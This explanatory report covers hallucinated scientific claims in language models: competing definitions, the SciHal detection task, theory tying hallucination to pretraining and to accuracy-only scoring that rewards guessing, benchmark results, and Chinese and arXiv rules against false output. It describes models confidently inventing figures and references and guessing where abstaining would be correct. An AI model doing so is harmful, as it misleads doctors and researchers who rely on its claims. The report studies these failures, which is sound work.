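# Hallucinated scientific claims: what it takes to forbid them and to check structured outputs for factual error

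## What makes a generated scientific claim a hallucination?

A large language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, and a sampling procedure picks one of the likelier ones. This repeats until the answer is complete. The model learns to compute these probabilities by training on enormous amounts of text. Many products also use retrieval-augmented generation, which first searches for documents and adds them to the model's input. The documents shift the probabilities towards their own content, but the model still generates text the same way, and that process by itself doesn't check the finished sentence against the world. The same process can therefore produce an accurate report of a clinical trial or a sentence that only resembles one, in the same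 tone.

People usually call false statements generated by a model hallucinations. These errors are hard to spot in science because readers can't judge many of the details, such as doses, effect sizes, author names and molecular structures, by whether they seem plausible. Standards bodies, publishers and developers have begun to forbid systems or their users from producing hallucinations, and anyone who enforces such a rule needs to know what counts as one.

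Researchers do not agree on what counts as a hallucination. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% defined a hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Elsewhere in the literature, the audit found the word used for factual mistakes, departures from a source document, faulty reasoning and even answers in which the model admitted uncertainty.

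### The basic terms

A hallucination is a plausible, confidently stated output that is false or not supported by its supposed source. This definition combines two older meanings. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) trace the word to research on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the original. Researchers working on automatic summaries then used it for any passage that the source document did not support, even if the passage was true. As models came to answer questions without a source document, the word came to cover false statements too.

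Factuality is agreement with the world, and faithfulness is agreement with a given source. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a project that trained models to detect hallucinations, makes the same distinction but also counts an ignored instruction or a self-contradiction as a failure of faithfulness. An output can have either property without the other. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that is given the passage "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and asked where Holmes lives. It answers that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. The answer is true but contradicts the passage, so a specialist in summaries might call it a hallucination, while a specialist in general question answering might not.

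The words "confidently stated" exclude abstention, which means declining to answer or saying that one does not know. Kim and colleagues argue for excluding it because, unlike a confident error, an expression of doubt warns the reader to check. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought researchers should distinguish the two, and four had done so in their own work.

An atomic claim is the smallest statement in a text that can be judged true or false on its own. "In a 12-week trial, the drug lowered blood pressure by 9 points more than placebo" contains at least three: the length of the trial, the direction of the effect and its size. Liu and colleagues build a formal definition on this unit. Let *x* be the input, *y* the output and *C(y)* the set of atomic claims in *y*. Whoever evaluates the output chooses a reference world *W*, such as a source document, a database or a set of clinical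 guidelines, and a conflict policy *P*, a rule for which source prevails when sources disagree. A truth function *T* then gives each claim one of three values: true, false or unknown. The output hallucinates if and only if

*T(x, c)* = false for at least one claim *c* in *C(y)*.

One false claim among fifty is therefore enough. An unknown claim is not enough, which turns out to matter a good deal.

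A confabulation is a hallucination in which the model fills a gap in its knowledge with an invented detail, often a different one each time it is asked. Clinicians use the term for patients who produce false accounts to cover missing memories, with no intent to deceive. Kim and colleagues test for confabulation by rephrasing the question and varying the instructions and sampling settings, without adding hints. If the model answers any version correctly, they call the original error a "semantic illusion", after the way people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know it was Noah. If the model never answers correctly and never expresses uncertainty, the error is a confabulation. The labels become fairly stable at about ten paraphrases but still depend on which paraphrases are tried. Another paraphrase can turn a confabulation into a semantic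 illusion but never the reverse, so the measured share of confabulations is an upper bound on how often the model cannot retrieve the answer.

### One answer, claim by claim

Suppose a doctor asks a research assistant about solvaretin, an invented drug for high blood pressure. In this example only one trial of the drug exists. It ran for 12 weeks with 412 adults, and systolic pressure (the higher number in a reading) fell by 9 mmHg more on the drug than on placebo. The assistant produces this answer:

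> Researchers compared solvaretin with placebo in 412 adults. The drug lowered systolic pressure by 19 mmHg more than placebo. Lindqvist and Mora (2022) confirmed the effect in a second trial. The drug is safe in kidney disease (Okafor et al., 2021). Solvaretin prevents strokes by lowering pressure. National guidelines recommend it as a first treatment.

| Statement | The facts | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
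| Comparison with placebo in 412 adults | Correct | True, and faithful to the trial report |
| 19 mmHg more than placebo | The trial found 9 | Wrong number |
| Lindqvist and Mora (2022) | No such paper exists | Fabricated reference |
| Safe in kidney disease (Okafor et al., 2021) | The paper exists, but its authors studied absorption in healthy volunteers | Misattributed reference |
| Prevents strokes | No study has counted strokes | Unsupported causal claim |
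| Guidelines recommend it | True until a new edition dropped the drug this year | Outdated statement |

The wrong number is easy to classify because it fails on both factuality and faithfulness. The references are harder. A fabricated reference is a citation to a work that does not exist, and the one here contains two atomic claims, that the paper exists and that a second trial confirmed the effect. Fabrication can also be partial. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), a classification of errors in systems that answer questions about scholarly papers, records frequent cases in which the cited work was real but the DOI (the permanent identifier of a publication), the journal name or the authors were wrong. The schema has a separate entry, "reference confusion", for answers that mix up real sources and their content. The kidney statement belongs there because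 it is a misattributed reference, a citation to a real work that does not support the claim. The drug may well be safe in kidney disease, but Okafor and colleagues did not show it.

The stroke claim is harder to call false. Other drugs that lower blood pressure do prevent strokes, so the claim is plausible and might prove right, but the trial offers no evidence for it. Xu and colleagues call something close to this "fictional attribution", meaning information that is invented about a real thing and that reliable sources can neither confirm nor disprove.

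The sentence about the guideline is true according to the old edition but false according to the new one. For this reason, Liu and colleagues recommend that evaluators check claims against a fixed, "versioned" reference, and they name clinical guidelines as an example. Kim and colleagues treat information newer than a model's training data as a typical knowledge gap behind confabulation. That description fits a little awkwardly here, because the model reproduced a sentence that used to be correct and didn't invent anything.

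### The eight SciHal labels

A more systematic scheme comes from SciHal 2025, a public contest in detecting hallucinated claims in scientific answers. The publisher Elsevier ran it, using questions people had asked its research assistant, Scopus AI. *Overview of the SciHal25 Shared Task on Hallucination Detection for Scientific Content* (Li, Palfi and colleagues, 2025) describes how the organisers extracted 4,592 claims from the assistant's answers and paired them with the abstracts behind each answer, up to 20 per answer. Specialists in the relevant fields then labelled each claim by comparing it with those abstracts, so the labels measure faithfulness to the abstracts, not whether the abstracts are true.

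The examples below suppose a single abstract: "In a trial at Leeds, solvaretin taken with a low-salt diet lowered systolic pressure by 9 mmHg."

| Label | What it catches | Example claim | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Nothing wrong: at least one passage clearly supports the claim and none contradicts it | Solvaretin with a low-salt diet lowered systolic pressure | 38.7% |
| Unrelated and unverifiable | A claim on a different topic from the abstracts | Coral reefs recover faster in cool water | 4.1% |
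| Related but unverifiable | A claim on the same topic whose specific point the abstracts do not cover | Solvaretin prevents strokes | 20.3% |
| Entity error | A wrong name of a person, place, organisation or product | The trial took place in Lyon | 5.6% |
| Numeric error | A number that contradicts the abstracts | Pressure fell by 19 mmHg | 2.9% |
| Opposite meaning | A negation or an antonym | Solvaretin raised systolic pressure | 15.4% |
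| Missing information | An omission that changes the meaning, often a dropped condition | Solvaretin lowered pressure by 9 mmHg | 2.1% |
| Misrepresentation | Overclaiming, underclaiming, faulty logic, or a consensus implied where the sources disagree | Solvaretin cures high blood pressure | 10.8% |

A sound claim is labelled "entailment", meaning that the evidence, if true, makes the claim true. The share of claims under each label is weak evidence of how often Scopus AI errs, because the organisers had a language model insert errors into 65% of the claims to balance the labels. The scheme also has no label for a fabricated reference. Every claim comes with abstracts that a search has already retrieved, so its sources are known to exist.

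Annotators follow a decision tree, asking first whether the abstracts allow any verdict, then whether some passage entails the claim and no other passage contradicts it, and then whether a passage contradicts it directly, as with a wrong name, a wrong number or a reversed statement. Any remaining claim is labelled an indirect contradiction, which means missing information or misrepresentation. Specialists often disagreed about which label applied. A second specialist labelled the half of the data on which the first had disagreed with a language model, and the two specialists gave the same label to only 44% of those claims. Agreement was 55% when the labels were merged into entailment, contradiction and unverifiable. These were the difficult claims, so agreement over the whole dataset would presumably have been higher.

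The two specialists agreed more often on numeric errors than on missing information. Of the 27 claims that the first marked as numeric errors, the second marked 18 the same way. Of the 105 that the first marked as missing information, the second agreed on four and judged 37 to be fully supported. People can check a numeric error by comparing two numbers, but deciding whether an omitted condition was essential takes scientific judgement, and qualified readers differ on it.

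In *Natural Language Inference Fine-tuning for Scientific Hallucination Detection*, Schopf, Vladika and colleagues (2025), who won the three-label part of the contest, report a similar inconsistency in the labels, which they found by reading the data by hand. When a claim contained information absent from the abstracts, annotators sometimes chose "contradiction" and sometimes "unverifiable", with nearly identical justifications. Some accepted a claim only if an abstract stated it outright, while others also accepted what an abstract implied. When Schopf and colleagues had the model DeepSeek-R1 split each claim into subclaims before judging it, its verdicts became stricter than the annotators', because one unsupported detail could make it reject a claim whose general sense the abstracts supported. Splitting claims into atomic ones makes verdicts easier to reproduce, but it also means deciding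 in advance that small details count.

### Where falsehood and lack of support part ways

A claim that gives the wrong dose when the source gives the right one is classified the same way under every definition. The definitions differ on unsupported claims that aren't false and on false claims that have support.

Contested findings show the gap most clearly. Suppose one trial found that solvaretin improves sleep and another found that it does not. Under the SciHal tree, "solvaretin improves sleep" contradicts the second trial and "solvaretin does not improve sleep" contradicts the first, so both count as contradictions even though they cannot both be false. A definition by falsehood has the opposite problem. Under the formula of Liu and colleagues, the verdict depends on the conflict policy, such as a rule that the larger trial prevails, and they concede that such policies may be subjective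 when sources disagree. If the policy leaves the question open, the truth value is unknown, and a model could flatly assert either side without hallucinating. That seems too lenient for science, because a flat assertion hides the disagreement. The SciHal label for misrepresentation covers this fault directly.

A claim offered as a hypothesis usually has little support yet. A strict support test would mark "solvaretin may slow memory loss" as related but unverifiable, alongside the stroke claim, and a rule built on that test would forbid a model from suggesting anything new. The other definitions don't count such a claim as a hallucination. Liu and colleagues require evaluators to distinguish "X is true" from "X is likely true", and they exclude the second from their definition unless it comes with something falsifiable, such as a probability of 70%. Kim and colleagues classify low-confidence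 answers as expressed uncertainty. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in their survey *Large Language Models Hallucination*, also separate hallucination from creativity and acknowledge a grey zone between them. But if a hedge always excuses a claim, a developer can lower the measured hallucination rate by training a model to add "may" to every claim. A hedge also covers only the claim it is attached to: "Lindqvist and Mora (2022) suggest that solvaretin may slow memory loss" still asserts without qualification that the paper exists.

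Some false claims are accurate copies of a source. Shao (2025) opens *New sources of inaccuracy?* with an example from February 2025, when Google's AI Overview, the generated summary that appears with its search results, cited an April Fool's satire about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. The satire did contain the statement, so on a plain reading it passes the support test, as does an answer that repeats an article about bixonimania, an invented disease. Shao counts content as false if it contradicts "the best available evidence", and by that standard the bee claim is an error whatever its source. The formula of Liu and colleagues can give either result. Under the policy in their worked example of retrieval, the retrieved documents count as correct and override everything else, so a copied falsehood counts as true. A hospital that adopts such a policy is therefore certifying its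 document collection as well as its model.

A model with no record of the solvaretin trial might correctly guess that 412 people took part. This is not a hallucination if the term covers only false claims. Under the older definition from summarisation, however, a true addition that the source does not contain is still an extrinsic hallucination (an intrinsic one contradicts the source). Alansari and Luqman give the example of a model that correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797, which may be accurate but is absent from the reference text. Xu and colleagues count such additions as hallucinations only in tasks that require strict adherence to a given text. This seems right, because an addition that would spoil a summary of a trial report could be what someone asking an open question wanted.

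The guess also shows a limit of testing by answers alone. Kim and colleagues stop testing a question if the model's first answer is correct, and otherwise count a single correct answer to any paraphrase as evidence that the knowledge was accessible. Yet on the questions they classed as semantic illusions, one model answered a median of only 17% of paraphrases correctly, and another only 13%. Some of those correct answers may reflect knowledge that the model retrieves unreliably, and others luck.

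### The dispute over the word

Many researchers dislike the term "hallucination". Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, objects that it suggests a model has perceptions and experiences, and that it makes light of what can be a serious symptom of mental illness. The language columnist Ben Zimmer repeated both objections on a linguists' mailing list (Zimmer (2024), in *Slang Sense of "Catfishing"*). *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (Bender and Inie, 2026) adds the political objection that language that treats the system as an agent hides the people who built it and lets them escape responsibility for its output. In June 2026, Bender and Inie suggested "undesirable output" as a replacement in the newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000. That term avoids the metaphor, but it covers insults and bad formatting as well as false claims.

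"Confabulation" usefully describes filling a gap without intent to deceive. But it is also a clinical term, so Bender's second objection seems to apply to it too, and Kim and colleagues think it fits only one type of error. They cite a study in which about 40% of researchers preferred "fabrication".

Others prefer "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without concern for its truth, because they think "hallucination" wrongly implies a malfunction. Undark's *ChatGPT Isn't Hallucinating, It's Bullshitting* (2023) argues that a chatbot that puts the population of Mars at 2.5 billion is behaving as its makers designed it to, and that the relevant intent is the makers'. On this view, a lucky guess has the same defect as a wrong answer. Fisher (2024) partly agrees in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, arguing that language models can bullshit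 when they answer a factual question with content that nothing has first assessed for truth, but that they can avoid this with suitable guardrails.

Liu and colleagues argue that the word "hallucination" is too entrenched to ban or replace. They would prefer that people who use it state which reference they are judging against.

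## Why do language models invent scientific facts?

Researchers can study the causes of hallucination without settling how to define it. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) divide all plausible texts into valid ones and errors, and ask how often a model has to produce an error. They trace hallucinations to two causes. The first stage of training leaves a model guessing at facts it has never seen, even if its training text contains no mistakes. Developers then compare models using tests that reward guessing. The paper appeared in *Nature* after a September 2025 preprint, and three of its four authors worked at OpenAI.

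The paper opens with an example from November 2025, when the authors asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek offered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none abstained or asked for context.

### Generating and judging

Kalai and colleagues analyze pretraining, the first stage of training, in the best case, where every training text is valid. They compare generating valid text with judging whether a text is valid. The judging task, which they call "is it valid?", is to correctly label a set of texts, half of them valid texts from the training distribution and half errors picked at random.

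Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every text. Let *V* be the set of valid texts and *E* the set of errors. A simple rule turns the model into a judge: label a text valid if the model's probability for it is above 1/|*E*|. That is the probability each error would have if the model generated only errors, all equally often. Now let *g* be the share of the model's own output that consists of errors, and *m* the share of test items that the rule labels wrongly. Theorem 1 is

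*g* ≥ 2*m* − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ.

Leaving aside the last two terms, a model generates errors at least twice as often as it misjudges test items. The factor of two comes from the judge's mistakes on each side of the threshold. When the judge accepts an error, *m* rises by that error's share of the test, 1/(2|*E*|). But the judge accepts an error only if the model generates it with a probability above 1/|*E*|, so the same error adds more than twice as much to *g*.

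Suppose the judge rejects valid texts because the model gives them low probabilities. If these texts make up 30% of the training distribution, they make up 15% of the test and add 15 percentage points to *m*. A calibrated model, whose probabilities match the frequencies in its training text, also generates low-probability texts about 30% of the time. Nearly all of that 30% must be errors, because there are only |*V*| valid texts and the model gives each rejected one a probability of at most 1/|*E*|.

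The two correction terms account for simplifications in this argument. The ratio |*V*|/|*E*| is small whenever there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with birthdays, where one date is correct and 364 are not. The term δ measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the share of training text above the threshold and the share of the model's output above it. Pretraining tends to close this gap because, while it exists, multiplying the probabilities of all the texts above the threshold by a common factor, and rescaling the rest to match, would improve the model's predictions. A model flexible enough to make that adjustment can therefore still improve until δ is near zero.

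### Facts that appear only once

The theorem turns a question about generating statements into one about how hard it is to tell correct statements from errors. Correct spelling is easy to tell from misspelling because it follows patterns, but a fact that follows no pattern is hard to tell from an error unless the model has seen it.

Suppose a training set contains many statements of the form "this compound melts at 143 °C", each rounded to a whole degree within a range of 300 degrees. Common substances such as caffeine appear repeatedly, but 20% of the statements concern a compound that appears nowhere else. Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate. By their Theorem 3, a model that has only been pretrained should give a wrong melting point at least about 20% of the time, if it is asked about each compound as often as the compound appeared in training.

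The singleton rate matters because it estimates how much the model never saw, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the statements so far concern compounds mentioned only once, then about a fifth of new statements will concern compounds that have not come up at all. The model may still remember every compound it saw once.

The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, uses the fact that training cannot depend on an answer that was never in the data. The proof can therefore treat the melting points of unseen compounds as if they were chosen after training ended. The judge can do no better than chance on those compounds. They account for about 20% of the questions, so *m* is at least about 10%, and doubling it gives 20%.

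The full bound is less tidy. With *s* for the singleton rate, *N* for the number of training examples and |*E*| for the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, it is

*g* ≥ *s* − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ,

and it holds with a probability of at least 99%. The 2 is there because each question has two valid responses, the correct value and "I don't know". With 299 wrong values this term costs only 0.7 percentage points. The term in *N* costs much more. For a perfectly calibrated model and a hundred million examples, the guaranteed error rate is about 18%, but for a million examples it is only about 7.5%. The looseness is in the guarantee and need not reflect how models behave. The same theorem includes a matching recipe, a calibrated learner that memorises every answer it has seen and guesses at random on the rest, and its error rate comes out at roughly the singleton rate.

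Real training doesn't fully match the theorem's assumptions, which are that each correct answer is random and unrelated to the others, that a fact has only one written form, and that users ask about the same things the training text covers. Melting points don't fully fit the first assumption, since similar compounds often melt at similar temperatures. A model could use that pattern to estimate a melting point, though probably not to the exact degree. Kalai and colleagues expect mistakes in the training text, or several ways of stating each fact, to raise the error rate further. They also cite an experimental study by Miao and Kearns (2026), *Hallucination, monofacts, and miscalibration*, as largely confirming the link between singletons, calibration and hallucination.

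Fabricated references do not fit this explanation well. They have been a notorious kind of hallucination, yet few paper titles should be singletons, because authors publicise their work and titles tend to appear on web pages, in CVs and in other papers' reference lists. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be that neural networks store titles less reliably than a database does. A model that represents its subject poorly will make errors however often the facts appear in its training data. Their clearest example is a type of language model from the 1980s that predicted each word from only the previous two. It would make the same prediction after "She lost it and was completely out of" as after the same sentence with "He", because both end in "out of". The first should continue with "her mind" and the second with "his mind", so the model must be wrong at least half the time on this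 pair.

### How scoring rewards a guess

Further training after pretraining can teach a model to abstain. Kalai and colleagues think hallucinations persist after this training largely because of how developers measure success. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. A guess with a 5% chance of being right then scores 0.05 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero, so guessing is always the better strategy.

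The paper examined ten prominent tests from four leaderboards and found that only one, WildBench, gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even on WildBench, a reply of "I don't know" might get 3 or 4 points out of 10, while a fair answer containing hallucinations could get 5 or 6. The paper also compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy would put o4-mini above GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini gave more than three times as many wrong answers.

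Penalising errors changes the best strategy. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *L* points. If the chance of being right is *p*, answering earns on average

*p* − *L*(1 − *p*).

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*), which Kalai and colleagues call the threshold *t*. The table applies this threshold to an answer with a 60% chance of being right.

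| Penalty *L* | Threshold *t* | Average score for answering at 60% | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | Answer |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | Answer |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | Abstain |

The right penalty depends on the use. An invented acronym does less harm than an invented weight limit for a lift, and a wrong drug dose would presumably deserve a penalty well above 9. Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea in human exams. Kalai and colleagues add the idea of stating the penalty in the question itself, which they call an "open rubric", so that a model can adjust how often it abstains.

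They tested this in February 2026 with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on all the SimpleQA questions. Each model answered either directly or with a consistency check, in which it produced two independent answers, judged whether they agreed and abstained if they did not. The table below shows the results when the question did not mention scoring. The shares of wrong answers are approximate and were calculated from the published scores by subtraction.

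| Model | Correct, direct | Wrong, direct | Correct, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the wrong answers, but it also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer competing on an accuracy leaderboard would leave it out. Stating the penalty helped even without the check. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. Adding the check raised all four models' scores further.

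Kalai and colleagues also report that under open rubrics the check beats direct answering even with no penalty, which would remove the conflict with accuracy. This result is weaker than it sounds because, when the penalty was zero, they used a different procedure in which the model picked the better of its two answers and did not abstain. The experiment also shows only which methods a scoring rule would favour. It does not show whether models trained under new leaderboards would hallucinate less, though that is a plausible prediction.

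The results for high penalties matter more for science. Even when the question stated a penalty of 3 or 9, all four models had negative average scores without the check, so they would have scored higher by declining every question. Most abstained more as the penalty rose, but still far too little, so instructing a model to answer only when it is 90% sure does not make it do so.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

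Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argue in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that no language model can be free of hallucination. They define truth as a function that gives one correct output for every possible input, and they count any other output as a hallucination. Their proof takes a list of models and constructs a truth function that differs from all of them. The correct answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 differs from the answers of models 1 and 2, and so on. A computer could calculate this function, and every model on the list gets infinitely many questions wrong.

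The theorem holds for any computable model, whatever its design or training data. But the truth function is constructed only to contradict the models, so the theorem gives no error rate for questions about drugs or compounds. It also counts "I don't know" as a hallucination whenever the function specifies another answer, whereas this report's definition never counts abstaining as a hallucination.

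In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved an earlier form of the singleton bound that did not include prompts or abstentions. A model can escape the bound by giving up calibration, the condition named in the title. For example, a model that replies "I don't know" to everything makes no errors. This does not contradict Theorem 1, because the model's output looks nothing like its training text, which makes the gap δ so large that the bound falls to zero or below.

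*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a 2025 preprint by Kalai and his co-authors, gives a more useful counterexample. A system with a calculator and a database of questions and answers could answer whatever they cover and reply "I don't know" to everything else. As long as the database is correct, the system never hallucinates. If abstention is allowed, this refutes the claim that every system must hallucinate, but it does not show that a system can avoid hallucinating and still answer the open-ended questions people use language models for. To abstain on exactly the questions it would get wrong, a model has to tell its valid answers from its errors, which is the judging task of Theorem 1. The consistency check is one attempt at this task, and it left between 9% and 20% of answers wrong.

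So a developer can always obey a ban on hallucinations by making a model answer less. The theorems do not settle how much less.

### How current models score

AA-Omniscience, a test from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, scores models in roughly the way that Kalai and colleagues recommend. It covers business, law, health, software, the humanities, and science and engineering. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining, which corresponds to *L* = 1. When the test launched in November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). On the current version, described in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 67 at its highest reasoning setting, even though the firm had removed questions that had become too easy.

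The test also reports a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. It is

incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted).

The hallucination rate leaves correct answers out of its denominator, so it measures how often a model answers wrongly when it fails to answer correctly, not how many of its answers are wrong. Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly. Its net score of 67 implies that about 12% of its responses were wrong, which leaves about 9% partially correct or unanswered. Its hallucination rate is therefore about 12/21, or 57%, almost five times the share of its responses that were wrong.

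The hallucination rate can also rise while a model becomes more accurate. In September 2026, on the older version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured accuracy of 65.4% for Claude Fable 5 and 67.2% for Fable 5.1. The hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6% because the newer model attempted more of the questions it could not answer correctly. Wrong answers grew only from about 22% to 24% of all questions, and the net score did not change.

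Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, had a hallucination rate of 51% on the older version, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. OpenAI used a different measure in its announcement of GPT-6 Astra. Archived copies of that page gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% shortly before the launch and 2% about two hours later (Fortune, 2026). A buyer could therefore see both 2% and 51% reported for the same model.

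The lowest rate on the current version is 4%, which Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reached at its medium reasoning setting and Gemini 4 Argon at its high one. The setting seems to matter, since *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), gave a rate of 11% for Carbon at its launch. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is third at 8%. A model can get a low rate without knowing much, since one that declined every question would score 0%.

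Which model is best therefore depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. At a penalty of 1, Fable 5.2 comes first. If the penalty were 9 and it answered as before, its 79 correct and 12 wrong answers per hundred questions would score 79 − 108 = −29, worse than answering nothing. Carbon at its medium setting gets at most four questions in a hundred wrong, so it would overtake Fable 5.2 if it answered more than about 5% correctly.

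## Who forbids false scientific output, and are the bans enforced?

Whoever designs a test's scoring sets the penalty for a wrong answer, but outside a test someone has to write a rule, notice the breach and impose the penalty. A prohibited output class is a kind of output that a standard, a policy or a developer's rule forbids. Chinese standards bodies, the preprint server arXiv and the companies that build the models have all written rules that bear on false science, but the rules forbid different things.

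| Rule | What it is aimed at | Whom it binds | How a breach comes to light | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese national standard GB/T 45654-2025 | Content that grossly contradicts common scientific knowledge or mainstream perception | Providers of AI services to the public | Test questions, drawn at random | The service fails its assessment, if enough answers are bad |
| arXiv's penalty | Proof that authors did not check a model's output | Authors of papers | Screening software, moderators, readers' complaints | A one-year ban |
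| OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution | Lying, false confidence, factual errors | The company's own models | The company's own tests | More training |

### A standard with a 90% pass mark

The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) took effect on 1 November 2025. Its GB/T code means it is recommended, not mandatory, but providers have good reason to follow it because it supports the filing and registration of AI services that can shape public opinion.

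Its Appendix A lists 31 risks in five groups. Groups A.1 to A.4 contain 29 of them, including incitement to subvert the state, discrimination, breaches of intellectual property and defamation. The other two are in group A.5, which concerns services with higher safety requirements, such as medical information and psychological counselling. One is "inaccurate content that is grossly inconsistent with common scientific knowledge or mainstream perception", in the English translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The other is content that has no gross errors but cannot help the user. It is unclear whether A.5 applies to a general-purpose chatbot when someone asks it about a drug.

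To test a service, the provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions. Each risk in A.1 and A.2 needs at least 50 questions, and every other risk, including inaccurate content, needs at least 20. Whoever runs the assessment then draws at least 1,000 questions at random and checks the answers by hand. They make a second draw of at least 1,000 and check those answers with keywords and classification models. In both checks, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. The test method, in section B.2.2.2, has no separate pass mark for any single risk.

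Suppose a medical chatbot has a bank of exactly 2,000 questions, 20 of which test for inaccurate content. A draw of 1,000 would include about ten of those. If the chatbot answered all ten with gross falsehoods, it would lose one percentage point, and it can lose ten points and still pass. Even if the draw included all 20, the chatbot would lose only two points. Gross scientific errors in other answers would count too, but most of the other questions test for things like incitement or leaked trade secrets. A careful provider of medical advice would presumably write far more than 20 questions about accuracy, but only 20 are required.

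Every service, medical or not, must also use technical measures that bring its output closer to common scientific knowledge and reduce errors. For this duty, the assessor reads the provider's technical documents to check that such measures exist. The duty doesn't specify an error rate, so a provider can meet it with measures that hardly work.

The standard's other requirements mostly don't cover scientific error. A provider must keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords, but the library only has to cover the 17 risks in A.1 and A.2. Leaving out A.5 is sensible, since a false sentence can use the same words as a true one. The listed risk closest to scientific error is "dissemination of false and harmful information" in A.1, which a provider could use against known health rumours. A provider also must not train on a source if more than 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy", but that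 phrase refers mainly to the risks in A.1 to A.4, so a website full of mistaken but otherwise lawful chemistry could pass.

The standard also restricts abstention, which the previous section described as the one sure way to obey a ban on hallucinations. A service should refuse questions that are obviously extreme or try to elicit illegal content, and answer all others. The assessor checks this with a second question bank, which includes health questions, and the service may refuse no more than 5% of the questions in that bank. If the assessor counts "I don't know" as a refusal, a model that abstains whenever it is unsure could fail. In a medical service, the same reply might also count as content that cannot help the user.

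#### What "mainstream perception" does to a minority finding

As worded, A.5 tests a claim against what most people or most scientists accept, which is different from testing its factuality or faithfulness. In the early 1980s, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren argued that a bacterium was responsible, and later won a Nobel Prize for the discovery. A chatbot that asserted their view in 1985 would have been right but would have contradicted mainstream perception. Because A.5 joins its two standards with "or", the claim might have violated A.5 even though it agreed with the evidence.

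The word "grossly" gives a provider some leeway, and so does attribution. "Two researchers in Perth report that bacteria cause ulcers" is a statement about a paper, so it isn't inconsistent with common knowledge. A provider can reduce its risk by training its model to report minority findings as minority findings, which is good practice anyway. But a cautious provider may go further and drop them, since this test doesn't penalize leaving out a correct new result.

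The clause's larger gap is that it misses errors that agree with mainstream science. Probably none of the faults in the solvaretin answer, the invented drug example from the first section, is gross enough to count. A fall of 19 mmHg instead of 9 is plausible for a blood-pressure drug. The paper by Lindqvist and Mora does not exist, but its supposed finding contradicts nothing. The clause would cover a chatbot that recommends bleach for cancer, but it would miss most of the errors that make generated science hard to check.

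Regulators may not hold providers even to the explicit requirements. CSET writes in its introduction to the translation that it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given how fiercely Chinese developers compete and how quickly they replace their models.

### What arXiv punishes

arXiv is a server on which physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced a penalty on X. It applies when a paper contains "incontrovertible evidence" that its authors left a language model's output unchecked, according to the text of the announcement in 404 Media. The authors lose the right to post for a year, and afterwards a reputable peer-reviewed venue must accept their papers before arXiv will take them.

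Dietterich's examples of such evidence were hallucinated references and chatbot remarks left in the text, such as an offer to revise a summary or a note that the numbers in a table are placeholders. None of these is a scientific finding. arXiv is punishing carelessness, and it treats a fabricated reference as proof because an author who had looked for the paper would have found that it did not exist. A wrong effect size is much weaker evidence of carelessness, since careful authors make such mistakes too. In an interview with Nature, Dietterich wondered what else authors had missed if they skipped even the simplest checks.

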